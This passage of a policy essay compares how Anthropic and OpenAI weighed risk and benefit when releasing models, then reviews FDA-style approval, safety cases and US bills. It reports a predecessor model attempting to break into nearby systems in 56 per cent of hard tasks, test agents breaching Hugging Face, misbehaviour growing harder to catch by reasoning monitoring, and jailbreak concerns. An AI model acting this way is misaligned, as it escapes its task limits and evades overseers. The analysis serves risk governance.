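METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined one of those ratings. METR found that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. The company had therefore based its rating mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

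### The same conclusion with a higher risk

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its models pursue harmful aims of their own, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was also less confident than before about what its models could do, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

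Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months on conversations with outside contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz adds that about 50,000 people took part and that the filters were off because a label marked the traffic as internal. A residual risk rating assumes that the protective measures are in place, so an error like this can make the rating wrong even if the tests of the model were right. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself and revised one of its February ratings from "very low" to "low".

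By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test, citing its safeguards, its openness about risks, its support for some safety laws and its cautious handling of an earlier model. "They would think that," he writes, adding that the company obviously cannot be objective about it. He finds some merit in several of the claims and can see both sides.

The lack of objectivity would matter less if outsiders could check the comparison of risk and benefits. The risk rating rose by one step on a verbal scale, the company did not quantify the benefits, and the result stayed the same. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many more steps the risk would have to rise before the result changed.

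Anthropic quantified part of the risk. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it estimated a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop a new biological weapon worse than COVID-19. It gave each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5 to 20 per cent chance of release per decade. At the top of every range, one group would have a 1 in 500 chance per decade of causing such a disaster. It would take about ten groups to reach 1 in 50, which Anthropic treats as a high estimate. Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are too low.

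A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2 per cent a year. Anthropic says a 1 per cent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so 0.2 per cent would mean at least tens of billions a year. Only an unknown part of that would be due to Anthropic's models, and the high estimate may be far too high. Still, someone could compare this figure with a benefit if the benefit were also quantified.

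The August report also describes "Model 2", which Anthropic does not plan to sell. It is somewhat more capable than the strongest model the company had released, and staff use it heavily for programming and research. Axios quotes the company as saying that it often trains experimental models it doesn't intend to release. Even without a release, outsiders would be among those harmed if someone stole Model 2 or it sabotaged safety research, while Anthropic gets most of the direct benefit.

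When Anthropic deployed Claude Fable 5.1, it again assessed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI began treating a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026.

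A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find serious unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing, stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling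 risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed work on a model because of its hacking ability.

During a recent OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and isolated its training systems more tightly. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

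OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also found a way to take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

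OpenAI planned for two ways such a model could do serious damage. Criminals could misuse it, or it could attack something without permission. To counter misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, made it more cautious with accounts that looked risky, and improved the filters around it. The company also trained the model to stay within the limits of its task and added automatic checks that stop suspicious activity, to guard against unauthorised action.

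OpenAI also restricted Astra's most dangerous function, advanced cybersecurity work. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for this. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Everybody else would get a version that refused much of this work.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming the rating.

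### The rule OpenAI applied

The framework required Astra's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI believed they did. The framework attaches no probability to "sufficiently", so OpenAI made a judgement about the safeguards rather than comparing the risk with a numerical threshold.

Most of the published evidence compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
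|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests written to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into nearby systems instead of doing a very hard or impossible task | 56% | 0% |
| Warnings for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated programming tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

The last result comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which it published on the day of release. OpenAI also acknowledged there that misbehaviour had become harder to detect by monitoring the model's reasoning.

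These are large improvements, but a safer model than the last one isn't necessarily safe, particularly if it is also much more capable. Astra let through 8.5 per cent of the forbidden requests in the first test, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41 per cent. If each answer that got through helped an attacker ten times as much as one from Sol, the expected harm would still double. OpenAI's other filters should catch some of what the model lets through, so the real rate is probably lower. The zero in the second test is encouraging, but even 100 trials with no attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

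OpenAI described the benefits only in general terms. It said it wanted the benefits of AI to be widely available, and called helping defenders find and repair flaws a central part of its approach to safety. Apart from a reduction in unnecessary refusals, the seven points in its release-day overview don't cover what the model would do for users.

OpenAI was more open about the safeguards' drawbacks, warning that they would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks without estimating their size, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits were too strict or too loose.

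OpenAI took benefits into account when it decided to release Astra, though it didn't write down how much they were worth. A defender of the rule could say that benefits are irrelevant once a company has made severe harm unlikely enough, and few people would ask a developer to prove the value of a model that posed almost no danger. But OpenAI could have reduced the risk from release to zero by not releasing Astra, so deciding that some higher level was sufficient makes sense only if the release was worth something.

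The speed of the decision is also relevant to Anthropic's collective action argument. OpenAI delayed Astra without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and still released it within a month. This shows that one company can manage a short pause on its own. It is weaker evidence that a company could manage a year-long pause, which is the sort of sacrifice Anthropic doubts one company should make alone.

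### Astra and FDA's factors

OpenAI had no duty to follow FDA's list of factors, but the list is useful for checking what evidence the company published and what it left out.

| FDA factor | Counterpart in the Astra decision |
|---|---|
| Type of benefit | Partial: OpenAI named defensive security work and wide access to AI |
| Size, probability and duration of benefit | None |
| Severity and type of harm | Yes: the Critical rating describes the attacks that Astra could make possible |
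| Probability of harm | Partial: refusal rates and simulated tests, but no estimate of how often attacks would succeed |
| Duration of harm | None |
| False results | Partial: OpenAI warned that its checks would stop some legitimate work |
| Uncertainty | Partial: OpenAI replaced a test that Astra might have seen and described some remaining concerns |
| Patient-reported outcomes | None |
| The disease | None: the model has no single problem to solve |
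| Patient perspectives | None: OpenAI cited no evidence of what risk users or bystanders would accept |
| Alternatives | Partial: comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly on safety |
| Risk mitigation | Yes: refusals, filters, automatic checks and restricted access |
| Postmarket data | Yes: continued monitoring and a team that responds to new ways round the safeguards |
| Novelty and unmet need | Partial: OpenAI said defenders needed these abilities but did not measure the need |

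OpenAI's decision most resembles an FDA review in risk mitigation, where the company did much of what FDA would want. It added protective measures, tested them, restricted the riskiest function to selected users and planned to adjust the restrictions as it learned more. But it presented almost no evidence of benefit, and an FDA reviewer could not have approved even a very safe implant on so little.

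Some of the gaps come from the nature of the product. OpenAI can't describe "the disease" for a model that people use for thousands of purposes, and nobody could survey everyone who might suffer from a cyberattack the way FDA surveyed people with obesity. OpenAI could more easily have compared alternatives, by asking how much more defenders would achieve with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol or another company's model. That is the comparison that matters for deciding how much extra risk to accept.

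OpenAI could have measured at least one benefit of the restricted function. It was already giving a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced abilities and reporting the two previously unknown browser flaws so that engineers could fix them. It could have counted how many serious flaws the testers found and how many the affected companies repaired within, say, a month. If companies repaired only 50 of 500 flaws found, wider access might help attackers more than defenders until repairs sped up. If they repaired 450, OpenAI would have good grounds for opening Daybreak Blue to more people.

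## Restricting access and requiring public approval

OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous function to selected users. Anthropic has a similar restriction, but offers the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026. Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lifts some of those safeguards, and only organisations vetted by Anthropic can use it.

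When a company decides who may use a model and for what, it gives the model something like an intended use. That could make benefits and risks easier to compare, but the company would still make the comparison. Under the fifth premise of the device argument, an accountable body must be able to refuse or withdraw the product. The European Commission recently gained such a power, but US law does not yet give any agency that role for general-purpose models.

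### One model for two groups of users

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, automatic filters look for risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. When they flag one, a less capable model usually answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). Security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access through separate verification programmes.

Anthropic can learn much more about the benefits of Mythos than about the benefits of Fable, because it knows which organisations use Mythos and roughly why. Anthropic could ask a security team how many serious flaws the team found and repaired in a year, then compare the answer with the risk that a team member misuses the model or loses control of an account. The benefit and the risk would come from the same use, as they do with an implant. If the risk outweighed the benefit for one organisation, Anthropic could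 end that organisation's access without affecting anyone else's.

The comparison should also account for alternatives. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, in a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos scored 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 81.3 per cent. Verified security teams can apply to use either model, so the extra benefit of Mythos on this test is about eight percentage points.

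| | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Any paying customer |
| Benefit that someone could measure | Flaws repaired, experiments completed | Results in one use at a time, such as programming |
| Risk that someone could measure | Misuse by approved users and stolen accounts | Dangerous requests that get past the filters |
| Still hard to assess | Rare, severe harm to outsiders | The same, plus the total benefit and uses nobody has thought of |

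Fable's filters exclude some uses of the model, but they cover only the dangers that Anthropic anticipated, and they do not define an intended use. A customer can still use the model for homework, contracts, software or advice about a divorce. The filters therefore reduce the number of hazards to assess without making the total benefit any easier to estimate.

### Imperfect screening and refused work

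Suppose 10,000 organisations apply for access to a restricted model, and ten of them plan to misuse it. A check that catches nine of those ten but wrongly refuses one in 20 honest applicants would admit one bad organisation and turn away about 500 honest ones. That might be a good trade-off if the model could help start a pandemic and a poor one if the worst likely outcome were a small fraud.

The check also applies to an organisation, but the person typing is one of its employees or somebody who has stolen an employee's password. Monitoring can catch some of the resulting misuse. Anthropic keeps conversations with both models for 30 days by default, though some eligible customers can still avoid storage while the company finishes a monitoring system that runs on the customers' own infrastructure. Access rules can also fail through simple mistakes, as when a wrong label left Anthropic's bioweapon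 filters off for its contractors.

Filters hinder people who pose no risk. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and took effect in under 5 per cent of sessions, which could still be nearly 50,000 in every million. In August, the company changed the biology filters, which reduced switches to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says users should see far fewer switches when they ask about symptoms or the meaning of a lab result. The change is clearly good for those users, but the 85 per cent figure can't show whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

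Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling the users affected. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. It later apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible. Hidden limits are a particular problem when measuring benefit, because a researcher might blame the model for a poor result that a safeguard caused.

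Restricted access is also unequal. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, an earlier programme for people who defend important software, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A small hospital outside the programme faces the same attackers as a large bank inside it. The hospital benefits if the bank's engineers find a flaw in a browser that both use, but nobody is likely to examine the hospital's own badly configured network. Hansson holds that a system of risk-taking must be equitable, which would require a developer to give organisations outside the programme some protection beyond the chance to apply for access.

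All of this depends on the developer hosting the model. Once somebody publishes the weights of a similar model, people Anthropic has refused can use that instead.

### The US government withdraws Fable

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users it covered, so it disabled both models for everyone.

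The government was concerned that a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards, would let people use Fable to find software flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the models without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called the new problem narrow. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

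The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

The episode partly supports the fifth premise. A public body withdrew a hosted model worldwide, far faster than FDA could have an implant removed from patients. But export controls are meant to restrict who receives a technology, and they do not require officials to compare a product's benefits with its risks. The order responded to a weakness in Fable's cybersecurity filters, but it also took the model away from people who used it to write essays. It also restricted access by nationality, which the company had no means of enforcing.

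In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had just lost its best product, so it had an obvious interest in more procedure. Still, FDA works under roughly those conditions when it refuses a device, and they make it easier for outsiders to find out whether a refusal was a mistake.

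### Borrowing approval from drug and device law

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether governments could license AI models as they license drugs. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and a government agency decides whether to grant a licence based at least partly on the results. The analysis implies that such a system can work only if the agency can say what the product is, the experiments can reveal the important harms, and the applicant controls the product well enough to take responsibility for it.

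Carpenter and Ezell think advanced models fit these conditions poorly, partly because the product is hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule, and a manufacturer that changes it needs a new approval. An agency could license an AI model's weights, the weights with their filters, or the finished chatbot. If it licensed the weights, it would approve Fable and Mythos together, although they carry different risks. If it licensed each finished product, it would have to decide whether Anthropic needed a new licence when it loosened Fable's biology filters in August.

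They also point to deep uncertainty about the harms, to risks that can spread from one place to another, and to the number of companies involved in building and using a model. The uncertainty is a particular problem for an agency that relies on experiments. A trial with 1,000 volunteers can show how often a pill damages the livers of the people who take it, but not how often a model's users will attack somebody else, because volunteers who know researchers are watching are unlikely to attempt an attack.

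Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest that regulators could learn from other kinds of AI regulation, and from better tests, before relying on it. A Senate bill with a similar aim, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would set up a testing programme to give Congress the data it needs for later oversight.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is more optimistic about borrowing from the FDA. Its report *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends approval gates where developers of the most capable models would have to satisfy a regulator before going further. The regulator would see the developers' evidence directly and keep overseeing the models after release. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on developers, because they know the most about their models and can best afford the tests.

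But a burden of proof is useful only if people know what would count as proof. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports licensing private companies to verify models, partly because the necessary tests do not exist yet. It says researchers "still can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with an OpenAI proposal to make government purchases of models depend on testing, and adds that the testing agency's capacity would limit the scheme. The FDA has a smaller version of this problem with its competency tests for medical devices, because those devices have an intended use.

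### Delay, concentration and capture

Critics have complained for decades about delays in drug approval. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Delay could be a bigger problem for AI, because Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months. At that pace, a regulator that took six months to review each version would finish after the developer had already replaced it.

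Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licences would concentrate AI in a few companies and become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. An approval process that cost $20 million would barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue but could put a small one out of business. Lawmakers can exempt small companies. A House draft from June 2026 covers only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The exemption helps competition, but a company with little revenue could still build a dangerous model.

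A related worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, OpenAI once openly advocated licences for powerful models. A company may support licensing because it is worried about safety, because it expects to get a licence more easily than its rivals, or both. FDA also depends heavily on fees from the companies whose products it reviews.

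These are good reasons to require approval only for the most dangerous models, publish the agency's reasoning and let outsiders appeal its decisions. They are weaker reasons to leave things as they are, because companies that write and apply their own release policies already have more influence over the rules than they would have over a captured agency.

### Safety cases and who accepts each risk

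A regulator could ask developers to submit a safety case, the structured argument that some policies already mention. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Because a safety case covers a specific setting, Anthropic could more easily write one for a vetted security team using Mythos than for everyone who uses Fable.

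Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. In the example by Feakins and colleagues, the top claim is that a model does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two events that could make the claim false: the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, or it only pretends to share its developer's aims. The next levels explain how the developer has controlled each event during development, at release and afterwards. Test results and other data go at the bottom, so a reader who doubts the top claim can trace it to the evidence.

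Feakins and colleagues think most work on safety cases for AI starts too late, because developers test a finished model and conclude that it is safe if they don't find problems. The researchers argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because planes don't crash during tests. A late safety case can also become "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the company had already decided.

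The safety case should also record each residual risk and everything the developer did to reduce it. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the risk or do more to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data include information useful for making weapons. The developer cannot remove all of this information, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some of these requests still succeed, so the developer adds another kind of safety training. Human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, and the risk owner may decide to accept that.

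The following entries, for an imaginary model, show what such a record might look like.

| Remaining risk | Measures already taken | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters miss one in 200 dangerous biology requests | Refusal training, filters, monitoring | Chief executive, then the regulator |
| A criminal takes over a vetted user's account | Identity checks, limits on each account | Head of the access programme |
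| The model flatters some users | Tests before release, sampling of conversations | Head of the chatbot product |

A record like this would be better than a statement that "the company" considers the risk acceptable. If the filters turned out to miss one request in 20, investigators would know who had accepted the lower figure and on what evidence. But the people in the last column are unlikely to be the ones who get hurt. Naming a risk owner shows who made the decision, but it does not give that person the right to make it on behalf of strangers, which is a good reason to require a regulator's agreement for risks to third parties.

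The paper is less convincing on extinction. Feakins and colleagues observe that an existential catastrophe would seem infinitely severe even if its probability were negligible, and suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But if the harm were infinite, the cost of a precaution could never be grossly disproportionate to it, and the developer could never stop adding precautions. Someone would still have to put a finite value on the harm or set a separate limit.

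### What New York removed

New York nearly adopted a release standard that resembled device law. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped the bill with others in California and Michigan that would make developers publish their safety protocols.

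Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the bar. Large developers must still publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, but not simply for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise less.

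The word "unreasonable" would probably have let a court consider benefits, since courts often judge whether a risk was reasonable by asking what someone gained by taking it. The state would have had to prove its case and could have asked a court to stop the deployment. The law that replaced this bar is closer to ISO 14971 because it requires a process and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

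The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows that the amended law also follows California's law by defining catastrophic risk in terms of the damage from a "single incident". A model that helped criminals defraud 500,000 people in separate crimes might therefore fall outside the definition, however large the total loss.

### Release standards before Congress

By contrast, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition asked for binding standards set by government instead of companies,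 independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

By early December, three bills had come closer to what the coalition wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This makes it the closest proposal to FDA's treatment of high-risk devices. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Requiring approval leaves open what the regulator should consider. FDA has to weigh benefits, whereas aviation regulators certify an aircraft as safe without considering whether it is needed.

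The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power, based on danger alone, to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

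The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would help someone whose computer a model attacked without being instructed to, but it might not help the heart patient whose operation a hospital cancelled because of malware, if a criminal had asked a model to write it.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees in July. The bill's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have no fixed test to pass before release.

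The table compares these proposals with the two versions of New York's law. Some answers are inferences from the kind of standard each proposal or law uses.

| Proposal or law | Condition for release | May benefit count? | Who carries the burden of proof? | Can government block or withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Depends on the approval standard | Developer | Yes, if it is dangerous |
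| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety framework and outside evaluation | Apparently not, for an emergency stop | Developer for its safety work, government for an emergency stop | Yes, in serious and immediate danger |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation, but no binding safety standard | No binding standard to count it under | Mostly government | Yes, if it is dangerous |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Probably | State | Through a court |
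| RAISE Act, as amended | Published safety framework | Only if the company's framework counts it | State, for a breach | Not for being dangerous |

The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the standard, because researchers often cannot settle questions such as whether a model would help novices make a biological weapon. When tests are inconclusive, the model stays off the market if the developer needs approval and has to prove that it is safe, but the developer can release it if the government has to prove that it is dangerous.

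Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring approval only for the most dangerous abilities. A developer could then release a product like Fable after showing that its filters worked, but would need separate approval to offer one like Mythos. For that approval, the regulator could consider a defined group of users and ask for evidence that they would benefit. It would also have to test whether the public version's filters could withstand a determined attacker, which was the issue behind the June order.

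A government with the power to withdraw a model also needs a practical way to do it. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). A shutdown would not stop copies that other people had downloaded, so the government's last real chance to refuse a model with published weights comes before its release.
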